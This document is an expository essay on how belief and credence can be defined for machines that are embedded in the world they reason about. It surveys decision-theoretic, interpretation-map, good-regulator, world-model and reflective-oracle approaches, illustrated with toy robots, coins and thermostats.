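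Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem of a bet changing the act, since nobody offers the agent anything. But it moves the definition of belief further from choice. An engineer can watch a robot choose between the bowl and the bin, but there is no action the robot could take to show that it would rather hear "war or fine weather" than "war or a billion dollars". The theory also requires infinitely many preferences, because Bolker's theorem assumes that the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones.

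The credences are not unique either. Suppose an agent assigns utility −1 to rain and 1 to dry weather, and has credence 0.5 in each. If we multiply her credence in every proposition A by 1 + U(A)/2, where U(A) is A's utility, and divide U(A) by the same amount, her credence in rain falls to 0.25 and its utility becomes −2, while her credence in dry weather rises to 0.75 and its utility becomes 2/3. These are the same numbers as in the umbrella example. All her preferences stay the same, as long as nothing she considers originally had a utility of −2 or lower.

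Herrmann lists ways to make the agent's credences unique. One is to require that utilities have no upper or lower limit, but that would be an odd condition to impose on a robot that makes omelettes. Another is to add the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable than others. This works, but those judgements are beliefs, so belief is no longer defined by preference alone. Herrmann assumes, for convenience, that the credences are unique.

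### What the agent controls

Herrmann mainly asks whether an agent can see herself as part of nature and still as someone who makes decisions, and is less interested in defining belief. He requires a theory of such an agent to represent all of her reasoning, including her reasoning about herself, and to contain only things she thinks are possible. Savage's theory meets neither requirement, because the agent has no credences about her own acts and has to rank acts that she believes could never occur. Jeffrey's theory leaves out the impossible acts and lets the agent have beliefs about herself.

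Herrmann still finds a gap in Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true, but he didn't specify which propositions those are, so whoever applies the theory has to supply the list of options. This is a version of the difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant raised about dividing the world into an agent and its environment, and Herrmann cites their work.

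He proposes that an agent controls something, in her own view, if her credences about it follow its desirability. He illustrates this with the titan Hyperion, who is wondering whether to fight the young god Apollo. The fight would be worthwhile if Apollo were alone, but not if his sister Artemis joined in. Hyperion can ask the prophetess Phoebe, who is never wrong but might ignore the question.

Herrmann's version has no numbers for this, so suppose that fighting Apollo alone is worth 10, fighting both is worth −10 and staying at home is worth 0. Artemis joins with probability 0.4, and Phoebe answers half the time regardless of what Artemis is going to do. If Phoebe says nothing, Hyperion fights, because the expected value of fighting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is better than 0.

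| Artemis | Phoebe | Credence | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | Answers | 0.2 | Stays at home |
| Joins | Says nothing | 0.2 | Fights |
| Stays away | Answers | 0.3 | Fights |
| Stays away | Says nothing | 0.3 | Fights |

Hyperion starts with credence 0.8 that he will fight and 0.2 that he will stay at home. If he learns that Artemis is going to join, staying at home becomes the better option and his credence that he will stay goes to 1. But his credence that he will stay, given only that Artemis joins, whether or not he learns of it, is 0.5. If Phoebe says nothing, fighting is still the better option and his credence that he will fight goes to 1.

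In Herrmann's strongest version of the condition, the options are a set of propositions exactly one of which is true. For each option A there must be some evidence E that the agent might learn, such that:

1. given E, A has a higher utility than every other option; and
2. P(A | the agent learns E) = 1.

Any evidence E that the agent might learn and that makes an option best must also make her certain that the option will happen. Learning nothing counts as a trivial case of E, which is how fighting passes the test. If Zeus were going to decide by lot whether the fight took place, news about Artemis would still make staying at home more desirable, but Hyperion's credence that he will stay at home would remain 0.2, so he would correctly fail the test.

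A weaker version covers agents who can only try. Learning E has to make A more likely than the truth of E alone would make it, but not certain. Herrmann applies this to an example Vavova uses in her reply to Hájek, in the debate about prediction. A runner is deciding whether to run a marathon, and has evidence that she might give up even if she decides to run. Herrmann says that the runner has partial control, and that one would expect a credence between 0 and 1.

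Herrmann takes a position between Levi and Hájek. He agrees with Levi that once an agent has learned everything she will learn, she is certain what she will do and has no decision left to make. Before that, she is uncertain what she will do because she is uncertain what she will learn. Hájek thinks that someone who is certain she will choose red wine can still choose white. Herrmann replies that this gives her a power that plays no part in her own picture of how the world will go. He accepts that, on his view, there is never a moment when the agent could really have done otherwise.

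This may be the right thing to say about a deterministic robot, but it causes a problem if the robot becomes certain by mistake. Like EDT, Jeffrey's theory can't evaluate an option with zero credence, so a robot that is wrongly certain that it will choose the bowl can't find out that the bin would be better. (Agents that reason by proof can get stuck in a similar way.) Herrmann's agents don't make such mistakes because he assumes that they are ideally rational. He compares them to gods, and deliberately leaves agents with limited computing power for later. So he deals with the fact that embedded agents are part of the world they reason about, but sets aside the fact that they are smaller than it.

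Herrmann also leaves open whether his condition is sufficient for control or only necessary. Suppose a loyal general decides whether Hyperion's army fights. The general hears everything that Hyperion hears and always does what is best for Hyperion. Hyperion's credences then follow desirability perfectly, although he has no say in the decision. Perhaps he controls the army through the general's loyalty. But a robot with an attentive owner would satisfy the condition in the same way, and its designer would want to know whether the robot or the owner was making the decisions.

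Herrmann's condition also takes credences as its input. That is reasonable for his purposes, but it creates a problem when the condition is combined with the definition of belief by choice. To infer an agent's credences from its choices, an observer has to know which options the agent had, but on Herrmann's account those options depend on its credences. An observer might be able to work out both together by finding the combination that best fits the agent's behavior, but neither account explains how.

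### Beliefs about things the agent affects

Garrabrant raises a more general doubt in a LessWrong post, where he claims that Bayesian probability is for things that are "space-like separated" from the agent. In relativity, the term describes events that can't affect each other. He reasons that the standard arguments for Bayesian probability assume that the facts don't depend on whether the agent believes them.

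Suppose the robot gets careless when it thinks the egg is safe, so that it drops the egg exactly when its credence that it will do so is below 0.5. It would drop the egg with a credence of 0.3, but not with a credence of 0.7. Whatever credence it has will be wrong by at least 0.5, and it can't correct the error by reasoning more carefully about the egg.

Levi's ban covers only the options that an agent is deliberating about and whatever is tied to them. Garrabrant's doubt extends to everything the agent might influence, including the omelette. But he is questioning the arguments for Bayesian credences in such cases, and some of those credences may still be sensible. The robot doesn't affect whether the egg was good when it came out of the box, so it can have an ordinary credence about that and work out from that what would happen if it used the bowl. This is close to Savage's separation of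 states from acts. An embedded agent, though, has to find out for itself which things it affects, and it needs beliefs to do that.

Beliefs about one's own choice can also have the opposite problem of being too easy to get right. If a robot always does whatever it is most confident it will do, it will be right whether it is certain that it will use the bowl or certain that it will use the bin. Accuracy therefore gives it no reason to adopt one belief rather than the other. Herrmann's condition would favour certainty about whichever act is better, but that reason is based on what the robot wants.

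## When a physical state counts as a belief

If the two umbrella robots have different beliefs about rain, something other than their choices must account for the difference. A definition of belief that answered the LessWrong author's complaint would mention only physical things, such as a machine's states, inputs and surroundings.

### Knowledge without error

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling proposed a definition of knowledge for machines in their 1986 work on what they called situated automata. A machine in a given state knows that p if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in that state. The state can be as simple as the position of a switch, with no sentence or number representing p.

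Suppose the robot cook tests each egg by dropping it in water, where good eggs sink and bad ones float. A switch turns on when an egg reaches the bottom. If the egg is good in every possible situation where the switch is on, the robot knows that the egg is good. An engineer can check this by examining the switch and the kitchen.

Now suppose the switch sometimes jams in the "on" position, so that it can be on when the egg is bad. On this definition, the robot then never knows that an egg is good, even when the switch is working. It knows only that the egg is good or the switch has jammed. Anything the robot knows by means of the switch must be true, so the definition allows for knowledge but not for mistaken beliefs. To explain a spoiled omelette, a designer needs to be able to say that the robot wrongly believed the egg was good.

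She could count only the situations in which the equipment works normally. The switch would then mean "good egg" even when it had jammed. But somebody has to decide what is normal, and the definition was attractive because it didn't seem to need anybody's judgement. Adding probabilities doesn't help much. If the egg is good in 95 per cent of the situations where the switch is on, we could give the robot a credence of 0.95, but a credence defined this way would automatically match the true frequency, so the robot could never be overconfident.

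### Reading a machine as a Bayesian

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) let an observer propose beliefs for a machine and then test whether those beliefs fit the way the machine changes. The observer supplies a model of how a hidden cause produces the machine's inputs, and an interpretation map that assigns credences about that cause to each of the machine's physical states.

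The map has to satisfy a consistency condition. Suppose an input s moves the machine from state y to state y′. The credences assigned to y′ must be the ones that Bayes' rule gives when we start from the credences assigned to y and learn s. If the hidden thing doesn't change over time, this means that for every hypothesis h,

P_y′(h) = P_y(h) · P(s | h) / P_y(s)

where P_y is the credence assigned to state y. If the hidden thing does change, the observer's model also has to describe how, and the credences have to keep up with it. When P_y(s) is zero, Bayes' rule gives no answer, and the condition allows any credences afterwards.

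One example from Virgo and his coauthors is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of observation. For instance, a counter might go up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. An observer might interpret the counter as working out which of two coins someone is flipping, one that lands heads with probability 2/3 or one that lands heads with probability 1/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them, so if the odds are even at zero, state n means odds of 2ⁿ to 1. Another observer might interpret the same counter as choosing between coins that land heads with probability 3/4 and 1/4. A head then triples the odds, so state n means odds of 3ⁿ to 1.

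| Counter | Odds on the 2/3 coin over the 1/3 coin | Chance that the next flip is heads | Odds on the 3/4 coin over the 1/4 coin | Chance that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.63 | 27 | 0.73 |

Both readings are consistent at every step, so the mechanism doesn't determine whether a counter showing 2 represents a credence of 0.8 or 0.9 that the coin favours heads.

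The condition does rule out some readings. Suppose an observer claims that the counter is comparing the 2/3 coin with a fair one. A head multiplies the odds by 4/3 and a tail multiplies them by 2/3, so a head followed by a tail multiplies them by 8/9. But those two tosses return the counter to its starting state, and one state can't represent two different credences. Readings with two coins work only if the biases add up to 1, like 2/3 and 1/3.

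Mistaken beliefs are now possible because the condition concerns only what happens inside the machine. If someone connects the counter to a fair coin, it will eventually reach 3. On the first reading, it will then have a credence of 0.89 that the coin is biased 2/3 towards heads. That credence is consistent but mistaken, since the coin is fair.

The condition doesn't distinguish the umbrella robots, however. The second robot's stored 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3 on rain, but an observer could interpret every number it stores as three times the usual odds. Its 0.25 would then mean 0.5, and the 0.4 it stores when it sees dark clouds would mean 2/3, which is what the first robot stores. Multiplying all the odds by a constant never conflicts with Bayes' rule. As Virgo and colleagues acknowledge, we can't tell from a machine's own dynamics which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether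 something outside the machine could settle this, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history.

Real machines also have trouble satisfying the condition exactly. Suppose the counter can't go above 10. Once it reaches 10, another head leaves it there, although the odds should rise from 1,024 to 2,048. If both coins can land either way, the only consistent interpretations of this limited counter as comparing two coins assign the same credence to all its states. Noise causes a similar problem. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor prove that if any state of a finite machine could follow any other after any input, however improbably, then every consistent interpretation assigns the same beliefs to all its states. Taken literally, this would apply to a memory chip in which heat could conceivably flip any combination of bits. An engineer would leave such accidents out of her description of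 the chip, but the condition would then apply to a description she had chosen. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor expect similar conditions for approximate Bayesian reasoning, which would suit an embedded agent better.

### Adding actions and goals

A machine's behavior can narrow down the interpretations of its state. Suppose the counter can pay 0.72 for a ticket worth 1 if the next flip is heads, and it buys exactly when it shows 3 or more. This makes sense if it is comparing the 3/4 and 1/4 coins, since the chance of heads is 0.70 when it shows 2 and 0.73 when it shows 3. With the 2/3 and 1/3 coins, the chance never exceeds 2/3, so it should never buy. Other pairs, such as 0.76 and 0.24, still fit, but offering tickets at more prices would narrow the range.

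All this assumes that a winning ticket is worth 1 to the machine. If it is worth 1.15, then on the 2/3 and 1/3 reading the ticket is worth 0.690 when the counter shows 2 and 0.724 when it shows 3, so the counter buys exactly when it should. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from preferences, and harder still when the observer also has to guess the goal.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. In the paper, an observer may attribute to a system any belief about its surroundings and any goal, as long as the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of achieving that goal at least once in those surroundings. The paper proves that every deterministic pattern of behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of surroundings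 and goal, because the observer can always say the system believes that behaving in any other way would leave it no chance of success.

The theorem makes it hard to pick out agents by their behaviour alone, since a system that acts at random times, in response to nothing in particular, can count as one if its schedule is fixed. McGregor and colleagues don't think such attributions are useful, but their framework can't rank one above another. They suspect the way to rank them has to do with agents' limited abilities.

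Goals can also distort the beliefs that an observer infers. Suppose the robot cook wants to make at least one good omelette and can't check the one it has just made, which has a 90 per cent chance of being good. Pressing button A would produce another good omelette if the first is good, but only button B would produce one if the first is bad. The robot should press B, because it needs another omelette only if the first one failed. An observer might conclude that the robot is certain the first one failed. In the framework, this is a legitimate way to attribute beliefs over time, provided that they always include the assumption that the goal has not yet been met. The observer can instead change the attributed goal so that only the first success counts, and update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule as usual. Both interpretations fit the robot's behaviour, but only the first treats the robot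 as pessimistic.

Even this flexible kind of updating can fail when memory is limited. McGregor and his coauthors mention the absent-minded driver, a problem in which a driver can't remember which exits he has passed. His best policy is to choose partly at random, and no state of mind attributed to him updates in the required way. Their framework also treats believing that a jar holds seven biscuits as the same as believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, because both describe the same possible jars, but a robot might need time to work out one from the other. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition has the same limitation, because it counts a machine as knowing every logical consequence of what it knows.

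### Thermostats, doorstops and tides

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Their proof covered only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a version for all good regulators using interpretation maps, with sets of possibilities instead of probabilities.

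In this setup, the agent and its environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps. An observer chooses a goal, a set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if some of those combinations form a group that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

Consider a thermostat that warms a room by one degree a minute when it is on and lets the room cool at the same rate when it is off. It turns off when the room reaches 22 degrees and on when it reaches 19. The group consists of "on" with 19, 20 or 21 degrees and "off" with 20, 21 or 22. The theorem lets us read the thermostat's beliefs from this group, so when it is on, it believes the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. These beliefs change consistently as long as each new belief includes every possibility the latest input leaves open. It may include others, since agents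 are allowed to forget. For example, after the thermostat measures 21 degrees and stays on, it no longer distinguishes 21 from 19.

Virgo and his coauthors prove that a system is a good regulator if and only if it has consistent beliefs of this kind about its environment, according to which its goal is always met.

The recipe is close to Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition, because when the thermostat is on, it believes whatever holds in every combination in the group where it is on. But the group leaves out situations in which regulation has failed, so the goal provides the standard of normality that the egg switch lacked. If somebody opens a window in January and the room drops to 10 degrees, the thermostat will be on and will wrongly believe that the room is at 19 or above.

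The observer sets that standard. She decides where the agent ends and what it is trying to do. In some cases, she must also choose between groups that would give the agent different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the model is as much the observer's as the agent's.

A doorstop shows how little the theorem requires. It has only one state and achieves its goal by existing, so by the theorem it has a model, but its belief never changes. A detective who interviews witnesses and rules out suspects would have a model that reflects what she has learned. The theorem covers both, and the paper leaves how to measure the difference between them for later work.

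*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to an older result in control theory. One illustration is a mechanical gate that keeps the water in a harbour at a constant level as the tide rises and falls. The first three assumptions are that the gate has no effect on the tide, that the water eventually reaches the right level and stays there whatever the system's starting state, and that once it does, the gate runs by clockwork without measuring the water. Together these imply that the clockwork models the whole system, including the gate. To show that it models the tide alone, the standard result needs a fourth assumption, that each state of the tide occurs with exactly one state of everything else.

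Baltieri and his coauthors find the fourth assumption hard to justify and note that the third excludes controllers that have to keep correcting for noise. They prove that any model of this kind has a consistent Bayesian reading, in which each position of the clockwork stands for the set of states of the world that can occur with it. These beliefs never depend on what the gate observes, and no state of the world is compatible with two of them. The LessWrong author could fairly object that the result explains how a clock keeps time with the tide but leaves out most of what we expect of belief, such as learning from evidence.

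### Models that competent agents need

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, ICML 2025) considers what an agent must have learned if, unlike a doorstop with its one job, it can achieve many different goals.

Richens, Everitt and Abel prove that, under certain assumptions, an observer who knows only an agent's policy can estimate every transition probability in the agent's environment. They assume that the environment is a controlled Markov process, with a finite set of states and a fixed probability for each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. They also assume that the agent can see the whole state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. For every goal of up to n sequential steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. When δ is small and n is large, the error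 in each estimate is at most of the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

The observer does this by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the robot cook is told to either press the left button and then get at most k clean breaks from ten eggs, or press the right button and then get more than k. A competent robot presses the left button if at most k clean breaks is the more likely result. The observer raises k until the robot switches from right to left. If it switches at 7, the probability of a clean break is roughly 0.7. Longer sequences of eggs give finer estimates, so the observer can recover a more accurate model from an agent that can handle longer goals.

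An agent that deals only with goals about the very next state may not need a model. Richens and his coauthors prove that one can learn nothing about the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect. They tested their method for recovering these probabilities on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

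This narrows the readings much more than the regulator theorem does, because the observer knows the goals and can vary them. But the agent is dualistic, since no state of the environment contains its program or the machine that runs it. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn if it could see only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to such cases.

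The theorem also does not guarantee that the observer can recover the beliefs of a badly mistaken agent, because the observer relies on the agent's competence to recover the true probabilities. Richens and his coauthors describe a variant for agents that do nearly as well as possible by the standards of their own model. This variant recovers that model, whether true or false, but it assumes that the agent has one. They decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

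### Definitions and trained networks

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks mathematicians to find precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that would let researchers measure both in an AI system. Levine thinks safety depends on beliefs as well as goals. For example, a drone whose only goal is to deliver a pizza is dangerous if its map marks a motorway as the customer's address.

The paper, dated September 2026, offers two starting points for a definition. In one, an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. In the other, active inference, it chooses both beliefs and actions to reduce quantities based on surprise. Both begin with a world model and a belief about the current state, then describe how the belief should change and guide action. They would be useful once someone had found the belief in a machine, but they don't explain how to find it.

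Levine also describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep succeeding when someone changes how their environment works. A thermostat isn't such an agent, because if we connect it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it makes a cold room colder. The theorem shows that if an agent does well across enough changes like this, an observer who knows its utilities can recover a causal model from its policy. Levine points out that the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model. If the observer has to infer the goal as well, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and model.

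*General agents contain world models* (2025), another version of the ICML paper, makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently general agent's activations (the numbers passing through its network) must encode a world model, because they determine its policy. But the observer recovers the model from what the agent would do for many different goals. While the robot is pursuing one goal, its activations may contain only what that goal requires. The theorem shows that the network's full range of responses contains the information, but not that the network is ever in a state that counts as believing it.

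Some researchers look for such states directly inside networks. In 2022, Li and colleagues fitted a "probe" that translates the activations of a network trained on a board game into positions on the board. Researchers can then alter the activations and check whether the network plays as if the position had changed. Richens and his coauthors cite 2025 work by Bush and colleagues as evidence that networks can learn to plan without a built-in model.

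A probe is a kind of interpretation map, and altering the activations tests whether the state it reads affects behaviour, which the consistency condition leaves out. If we move the counter from 0 to 3 by hand and it starts buying tickets, its state is a cause of what it does. That partly answers the worry that beliefs inferred from choices can't explain them. But both readings of the counter's state still fit the same purchases, as long as we adjust what a win is worth. Richens, Everitt and Abel raise two further problems. It can be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or in the two together, and assuming that the agent will adapt sensibly to altered activations comes close to assuming that it has a causal model.

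The complaint in the LessWrong post is therefore partly out of date, because there is now an exact condition, stated in terms of physical states and transitions, for when a machine can consistently have certain beliefs, including false ones. That may be enough for someone building a simple machine. She can decide that her counter is for comparing the 2/3 and 1/3 coins, give it credences of 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ), and set the price at which it buys tickets to match. It doesn't matter to her that another observer could interpret the counter differently.

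Nobody has made that decision for a trained network, and the condition doesn't settle it. Appealing to an observer also explains the machine's beliefs in terms of someone who already has beliefs. If the observer is a physical part of the world, we can ask what makes her brain states beliefs about the counter, and appealing to a second observer would raise the same question again.

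## Beliefs about a world that contains the believer

If we knew what makes a state of the robot cook a credence, we could ask how good its credences could be. An ideal Bayesian's credences obey the axioms of probability and, under certain conditions, approach the truth as evidence comes in. A machine inside the world may not be able to do either.

### A model that has to fit inside the agent

The most obvious obstacle is size, because Emmy is smaller than her world. *Embedded World-Models*, the part on belief in Demski and Garrabrant's series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that she would also have to model herself. A complete model of her world would include Emmy, and therefore the model itself, so it would take up at least as much room as she does.

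Some self-knowledge is still possible. A program can contain a full copy of its own source code, and the laws of physics might fit on a page. But the robot has no room for a complete record of the kitchen and its own memory as they are now.

An agent that can't consider every possible world may leave out the real one. A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true world a probability above zero, a condition usually called "realizability" outside game theory. Much of the appeal of Bayesian learning depends on this condition. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/1,024, the agent always gives its whole sequence of observations at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The agent can therefore accumulate at most 10 more bits of surprise than it would by predicting with the true hypothesis, however long it continues. Because this excess is limited,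 its forecasts of what comes next almost certainly approach the true probabilities.

The same limit applies to every hypothesis in the prior, true or false, so an agent without a grain of truth will still predict about as well as its best hypothesis. But according to MIRI, the agent's credences may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match the frequencies of events, and its estimates of averages and hidden causes may be badly wrong.

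The counter that compares a 2/3 coin with a 1/3 coin has this problem when it tracks a fair coin. Its number then moves up and down at random and returns to zero infinitely often. At each return, the counter's credence that the coin favours heads is back at 0.5, and the next flip moves it to 2/3 or 1/3, even after a million flips.

Adding a fair coin to its hypotheses would fix this, but Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* describes a coin that is harder to handle. It lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which works for independent flips of a coin with any fixed bias. For this coin, the estimates at the ends of the first four runs are 0.86, 0.19, 0.83 and 0.17, and they never converge. One could add a hypothesis for this pattern too,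 but a critic could then think of another pattern that the hypotheses don't cover.

AIXI's prior covers every computable pattern but is itself uncomputable. MIRI points out that even with this prior, the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives the true environment some positive probability.

### Certainty of every logical truth

The axioms of probability cause a different problem, because they leave no room for uncertainty about logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program might be unsure of the output because she hasn't seen the input, which she can fix by looking at the wire. She might also know the input and still be unsure, because the output depends on the 87,653rd decimal digit of π and she hasn't calculated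 it. She can remove that uncertainty only by thinking.

Under the probability axioms, if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A truth of arithmetic follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and the agent must be at least as confident that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the agent must be just as confident of that. A credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 seems sensible for someone who hasn't done the calculation, but it violates the axioms either way. An agent that satisfies them is logically omniscient, which means it knows every consequence of its beliefs.

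An agent whose credences slightly break the probability axioms can't count on correcting them by proving more theorems. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable procedure can give probabilities that agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, such as arithmetic, so a computable prior over mathematics contains no correct hypothesis. According to MIRI, if an agent starts from such a prior and updates on whatever it proves, its credences will oscillate wildly.

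This affects beliefs about eggs too. To learn from seeing an egg float, the robot has to know how likely each of its theories made that outcome. If it hasn't worked out what a theory predicts, it can't tell whether to raise or lower its credence in that theory.

### A program that does the opposite of the forecast

Even a robot with unlimited time and memory could run into a program built to prove it wrong. Suppose the robot must state the probability that a program will output 1. The program reads the forecast, then outputs 0 if the forecast is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

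| Forecast that the output is 1 | Actual output | Probability the forecast gave to that output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

A forecast cannot be right if it causes a different outcome. This happens by accident to a robot that drops eggs when it thinks they are safe. MIRI gives the example of someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. Two rock-paper-scissors players who are trying to win and can predict each other better than chance are in a similar position.

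If the program does this repeatedly, the robot can't have a grain of truth. Its forecasts give each actual output a probability of at most 0.5, so they give the first ten outputs together at most 1/1,024. If the robot were a Bayesian with a prior of 0.001 on the hypothesis that describes the contrary program, it would have to give those ten outputs a probability of at least 0.001, because that hypothesis predicts every output with certainty. This is a contradiction, since 1/1,024 is less than 0.001. With a smaller positive prior, the contradiction would take more outputs to appear.

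A forecaster is safe if no program in its world can work out its forecasts. AIXI is safe for this reason, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. An embedded agent can't rely on that, because some part of the world computes its forecasts and another part might do the same.

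Game theorists ran into this problem when they asked how players could learn about one another. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. They proved that play will approach a Nash equilibrium if each player plays optimally given its beliefs and its prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it assigns nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

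Sets of strategies for which this works are hard to find. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each robot believes that the other will press C until a particular round, or until its opponent presses D, and will press D from then on. Whatever round it expects, its own best strategy has the same form, so two such robots can each have a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit for tat, which starts with C and then copies the opponent's last move, a robot's best strategy may be one that the other hasn't considered. Before the work on reflective oracles, only small examples like this were known to have the property, and several proofs had shown that more ambitious combinations of conditions were impossible.

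### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

A direct way to make AIXI less dualistic is to have it predict its own actions the way it predicts its percepts (observations and rewards). Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what can be proved about it.

Wyeth and Hutter call the new agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the whole history of alternating actions and percepts, and it combines them into one universal distribution that gives more weight to short programs. When it acts, the programs that predicted the act gain weight, so its own behaviour is evidence about what kind of world it is in. They describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

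Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a world where each percept copies the agent's last output, either 0 or 1. AIXI's usual distribution gives the true percepts at least some fixed positive probability, however long the history gets. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the true percepts falls to zero.

The individual forecasts need not be terrible. The proof relies on a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who studied the universal distribution's own forecasts and chose the uncopied bits so that those forecasts would not converge on the copying rule. The forecasts fall short of certainty by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, and their probabilities multiply. If joint AIXI gave the correct percept a probability of 0.9 on 44 occasions, those alone would bring the total below 0.01.

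Normalising the universal distribution is a small repair that makes a large difference. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1, such as 0.6 for 0 and 0.2 for 1. Normalising divides both by their sum, giving 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised version learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, meaning that the probability it gives to the next true percept approaches 1. They think this probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

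The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because an adversary chose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions to get reward, and may never produce a sequence that confuses it. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because the agent's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to prove anything useful about those choices. They say they don't know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

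### Oracles that randomise

A reflective oracle deals with the contrary program directly. It is a mathematical device that answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?" The programs can use random bits, and they can also consult the oracle, even about themselves. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (When a program might run forever, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output.)

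Suppose the contrary program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle says yes with probability 0.7, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle should always have said no. If the oracle says yes with probability 0.2, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8, so the oracle should always have said yes. The oracle is consistent only if it says yes half the time, in which case the program outputs 1 half the time and 1/2 is the correct forecast. The oracle can also be consistent if the program uses a threshold of 0.3, by saying yes with probability 0.7 so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

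This works because the program gets a random yes or no at the critical point, whereas the contrary program in the table could read the number 0.5 and respond to it deterministically. The oracle's coin flips also have to be unpredictable. A physical agent gets its random bits from somewhere in the world, and a rival that could read them in advance could still do the opposite.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 and proved that they exist, without saying how to find one. Leike and colleagues proved that one of them is limit-computable, which means a computer can produce a series of guesses that converge on its answers. Their procedure fills in provisional answers to the first k questions, runs the programs concerned for k steps to look for contradictions, and either extends the answers or goes back and tries others. We could stop it at any time and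 use its current guess, but we couldn't tell how close the guess was.

These oracles make a grain of truth possible for a large set of strategies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a set that includes every computable strategy, along with the best strategies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the set their opponents are using. They say that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. When the players know the game and play it repeatedly, they approach a Nash equilibrium, in line with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In some games the equilibrium involves random choices, and the players come to randomise even though Bayesian reasoning does not require it.

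A grain of truth isn't always enough when the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid an option because it thinks the option could do permanent damage, and so never discover that it was wrong. Both papers get around this with Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credence, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Agents that do this explore enough to approach equilibrium even in unknown games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar oracle to obtain a grain of truth for agents whose hypotheses are whole universes with the agents in them.

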